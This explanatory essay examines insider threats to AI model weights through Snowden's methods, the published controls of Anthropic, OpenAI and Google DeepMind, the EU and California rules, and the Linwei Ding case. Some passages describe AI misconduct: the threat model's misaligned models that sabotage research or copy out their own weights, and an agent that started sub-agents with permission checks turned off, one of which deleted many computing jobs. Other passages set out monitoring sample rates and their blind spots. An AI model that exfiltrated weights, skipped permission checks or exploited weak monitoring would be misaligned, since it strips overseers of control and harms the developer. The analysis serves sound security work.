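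The SL5 standard's *threat model* page treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intended, and the threats the standard covers include models that sabotage research or copy out their own weights. Some ordinary defences against insiders, such as background checks and the prospect of prison, have no obvious equivalent for a program.

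Activity monitoring would also need different rules. It might have flagged Snowden's scraping tools for opening pages faster than anyone could read, but an AI agent may work that fast all day for good reasons. As with Snowden, security staff would need an accurate record of the agent's assigned task to compare with what it opens.

AI agents are easier to contain than Snowden was in one respect, because they can't physically carry files out on a memory card. An agent's direct route out is the network, where a limit on outbound transfers applies. The limit protects the weights because they are so large. It protects code and training methods much less, because they are small enough to send in minutes and an agent may need to read them to do its job.

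## What AI developers say they do about insider access to weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also strengthened protection of the model's weights under a set of requirements called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. Several of them would have made Snowden's copying harder, but Anthropic does not promise they will stop someone with his kind of access.

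### How an Anthropic employee gets access to weights

Under Anthropic's rule, an employee who needs the weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Snowden's powers in Hawaii came with his job, and he may have kept some of them after he left it. An Anthropic employee who changed jobs would lose access unless they asked for it again and someone agreed.

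How well the rule works depends heavily on the person who approves the request. Snowden's colleagues accepted his explanations, and one knowingly lent him a certificate. Anthropic hasn't said who may approve a request, whether that person has to understand the task, or how often approvers refuse. The refusal rate would be especially informative, because if approvers agree to nearly everything, the rule mainly produces a record of who had access. That record helps investigators but does little to stop a trusted colleague with a plausible reason.

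Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. In 2025 it called this limit preliminary and said it expected to lower it until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff computers. That helps against malicious software, but it wouldn't have stopped Snowden from using wget, which administrators in Hawaii were allowed to have.

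Some of these controls were in a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024. The company's history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists two ideas that suit the insider problem well. One was to give researchers tools for working on a model without direct access to its weights. The other was to plant decoys, including fake model weights, and raise an alert if anyone opened them. Opening a decoy, unlike moving large files, is never part of an administrator's ordinary work. The weakness is that some administrators would have to know which files are fake. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it was using decoys but did not say whether they included fake weights.

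### The insiders Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. Anthropic defines the two groups by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or "can request time-limited access" to them.

Snowden would have been a sophisticated insider by this definition, even though the House Intelligence Committee thought his methods took no advanced computer skills. So would an administrator who manages the storage that holds the weights, and any researcher eligible to request them. The standard therefore leaves out the people who could most easily steal the weights. Anthropic hasn't published how many such people there are.

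According to Anthropic, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. The timing suggests that the company was adjusting the standard to what it could meet, though it might also have been clarifying what it had always meant.

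Anthropic says it leaves out governments that specifically target it because it expects testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That reasoning doesn't apply to a single employee with a grievance or a cause, who has far fewer resources than a government and might gain a lot from a stolen model. The more convincing defence of leaving out such employees is that nobody yet knows how to stop a person whose job is to handle the weights, and that admitting this is better than promising otherwise.

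The company still held that position more than a year later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal computer security blog ai.rud.is, summarises a 186-page report in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with governments that use previously unknown software flaws. It wrote that no leading AI developer could currently meet that bar.

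The controls still apply to people who are out of scope, but Anthropic doesn't claim they are enough to stop them. An administrator at Anthropic presumably still needs a security key and a second approver, and the outbound limit applies whoever is sending the data. It is unclear whether the definition covers people who work for the cloud companies that Anthropic uses. The standard refers to "internal employees", which seems to leave them out. Anthropic says separately that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but gives no details of how it checks.

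### Changes in 2026

Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and in early April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to improve them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists the results. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless it is specifically allowed.

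Both changes would help against an administrator, but the first also shows that some accounts still had standing access eighteen months after Anthropic said it planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". These may have been accounts for customer data, or for software that has to load the weights unattended. Anthropic gave no figures from before or after the reduction. It may well have kept better records of that reduction than the NSA kept of the cut the agency claimed in 2013, but outsiders cannot tell.

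The August Risk Report lists ten controls on weights. According to ai.rud.is, they include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Hourly re-authentication would limit how long someone could use a session a colleague had left open. The location rule could block something like Snowden's evening visits to his old desk, if Anthropic keeps a current list of approved locations for each person. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it makes the controls look more complete than Anthropic thinks they are.

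### Who can override the policy, and who has checked it

Anthropic rewrote its overall safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems can automate most AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

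Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. Its plan for that stage is to collect records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. That would be a much better version of the activity monitoring that Hawaii lacked. But this plan is for detecting misconduct, while the recommendation also calls for restrictions to prevent it.

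Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, have to approve only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Changes to the policy itself need the board's approval. If Anthropic departs from a control it has described in a Risk Report, it commits to recording and reporting the change, generally in a later report, so the public might not learn that a control had lapsed until months afterwards.

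These rules cover decisions about risk. They don't show who can switch off a given control at a given time, though somebody probably can. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. Such exceptions could weaken the rule on weights, as they weakened the NSA's ban on thumb drives.

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's security. It holds several standard certifications that required audits, it pays specialists to attack its systems, and third parties reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic hasn't published the outsiders' findings in any detail. A certification shows that a company has a sound general security programme, but not that an administrator couldn't copy the weights.

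A full outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing redacted, so if they reviewed the security sections, they could at least tell the public whether the hidden caveats are serious. The existing example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examines Anthropic's argument, from February 2026, that its models posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The review doesn't cover weight security, which Anthropic discussed in a different part of the report, but METR's conclusion is a good reason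 to want an outside opinion on that part too.

### Gaps in the records

The August Risk Report gives an unusually specific example of missing records. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no record to confirm this.

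Nobody has suggested that these agents touched any weights. But stealing weights leaves the original file in place, so nobody would have noticed a file missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably prevent permission checks from being skipped, but its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Where monitoring exists, it often examines only a sample. Anthropic's monitors checked a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic involving tool use. Sampling can catch an agent that misbehaves often, but it is much weaker against a single theft, because a 0.2 percent sample would miss one relevant action 499 times out of 500. After filtering, staff reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system in early 2026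 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

In April 2026, workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use its models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the workers didn't reach any weights. If they had copied the weights, canceling the key would not have stopped them from using the copy.

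### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In a 2024 post about its research computers, OpenAI said that access to the storage holding model weights needs approval from more than one person, and that the network allows outbound connections only to approved destinations. These measures are much the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, is more general. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee can reverse them. The people who can accept a security risk are insiders, as they are at Anthropic.

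Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Because SL2 doesn't address insiders, the framework could classify a model as dangerous without recommending much protection against Google's own administrators. Google's recommendations also depend partly on what other developers do.

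An earlier version of Google's framework, from May 2024, was more specific about staff access. At one level, no one outside the core research team would be able to access the raw model on their own. A higher level would allow access to models only from tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. Snowden's workstation was nearly the opposite. Google presented these as levels it might apply and didn't say which were in place.

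### The steps in Hawaii and the controls that answer them

| Step in Hawaii | Control that answers it | Who states it | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk reading | Approval by a second person, and limits on outbound traffic | Anthropic, OpenAI | How low the limits are, and how often approvers refuse |
| Borrowed credentials | Physical security keys and hourly re-authentication | Anthropic, as reported by ai.rud.is | Whether anything detects an owner who unlocks a session for a colleague |
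| Unmanaged workstation | Approved devices, programs and locations only; tamper-resistant workstations | Anthropic; Google DeepMind in 2024 | How many exceptions there are, and whether Google uses such workstations |
| Removable media | Physical security of data centres | Anthropic, as a goal for July 2027 | Whether machines that hold weights have working ports |
| Unread logs | Central records with automatic alerts, and analysis by AI | Anthropic; the AI analysis is a goal for January 2027 | Which staff and systems the records miss |
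| Access kept after a change of job | Permissions that expire | Anthropic | How many accounts still have standing access |

The weakest row is removable media, which Snowden used to get the files out. Anthropic's published controls mostly concern networks and accounts, which makes sense for a company whose models run largely on other companies' computers. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, because it was building more of its own centres. It plans to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a longer list by July 2027, but the public version of the roadmap doesn't include that list.

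### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Signatories must list the attackers their security should withstand, and must include insiders. The code doesn't divide insiders by how much access they have, so it is unclear whether a developer could comply with it while leaving everyone who can request the weights off that list.

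The code also recommends specific measures, or equally effective alternatives. The measures include background checks on people who could obtain the weights, a register of every place where the weights are stored, and a review of access rights at least every six months. A six-monthly review might have caught permissions that Snowden kept after leaving Dell, but only by chance, because he flew to Hong Kong after less than two months at Booz Allen.

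California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and to follow what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply with weak insider controls if it hasn't promised stronger ones. Anthropic says it handles such legal duties in documents separate from its safety policy. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more than the publishing rule, because employees are much better placed than regulators to notice that a developer isn't applying a control it has published.

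### Linwei Ding and the lack of a confirmed weight theft

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who worked on the computers that train and run its models. According to the US Justice Department, in May 2022 he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, but none of the charges concerned model weights.

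Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, without telling Google, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, about nineteen months after the copying began, when it detected another upload. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance, so that he seemed to be at work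 while he was in China.

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His case resembles Snowden's in some ways that matter for controls. Google had records of the uploads but didn't find them until it became suspicious for another reason, and an innocent explanation delayed a full search. A colleague also lent him a form of identification. An outbound transfer limit sized for model weights wouldn't have stopped the uploads, because the files were small.

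No employee is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model from its developer. In the nearest example, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a compressed copy of an older model made by Mistral, a French AI company, whose head confirmed the leak in January 2024. The loss was minor, but Mistral's rules for its own staff didn't cover the customer. The lack of a confirmed theft is mildly reassuring at best, because Ding's copying went unnoticed for more than a year and a half, and a developer that did discover a theft would have reasons to keep quiet about it.

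### The cost of tight access

Developers' main objection to tighter access is that it slows their work, and Anthropic has given some figures on this. During the 2026 security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training new models, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual jobs, and most had done so by early summer. The disruption was large but temporary, and much of the effort went into replacing old systems and tightening settings, which a company doesn't have to repeat every year. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need.

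Tighter controls would permanently slow researchers, who would have to wait for approvals or work through restricted tools. Anthropic has been testing the extreme version, in which the work happens on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might already exist, and it delayed the project to work on more ordinary improvements first. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It hasn't published the results.

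Anthropic also argues that if one developer holds back alone, less careful rivals may end up leading AI development. This is a reasonable worry about pausing development, but a much less persuasive reason for loose access to weights. A stolen model could go straight to one of those rivals after the developer had paid to train it, so a company has a selfish reason to prevent theft even if no other company does.

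Some of the burden is also avoidable, since much research can be done with tools that don't expose the weights. Anthropic has tried to save reviewers' time by having Claude help check routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This makes a second review quick enough to require more often, though it means relying on a model to help guard the systems that hold its own weights. Anthropic also says it will soon start running some finished models in isolated environments, which is easier than isolating research.
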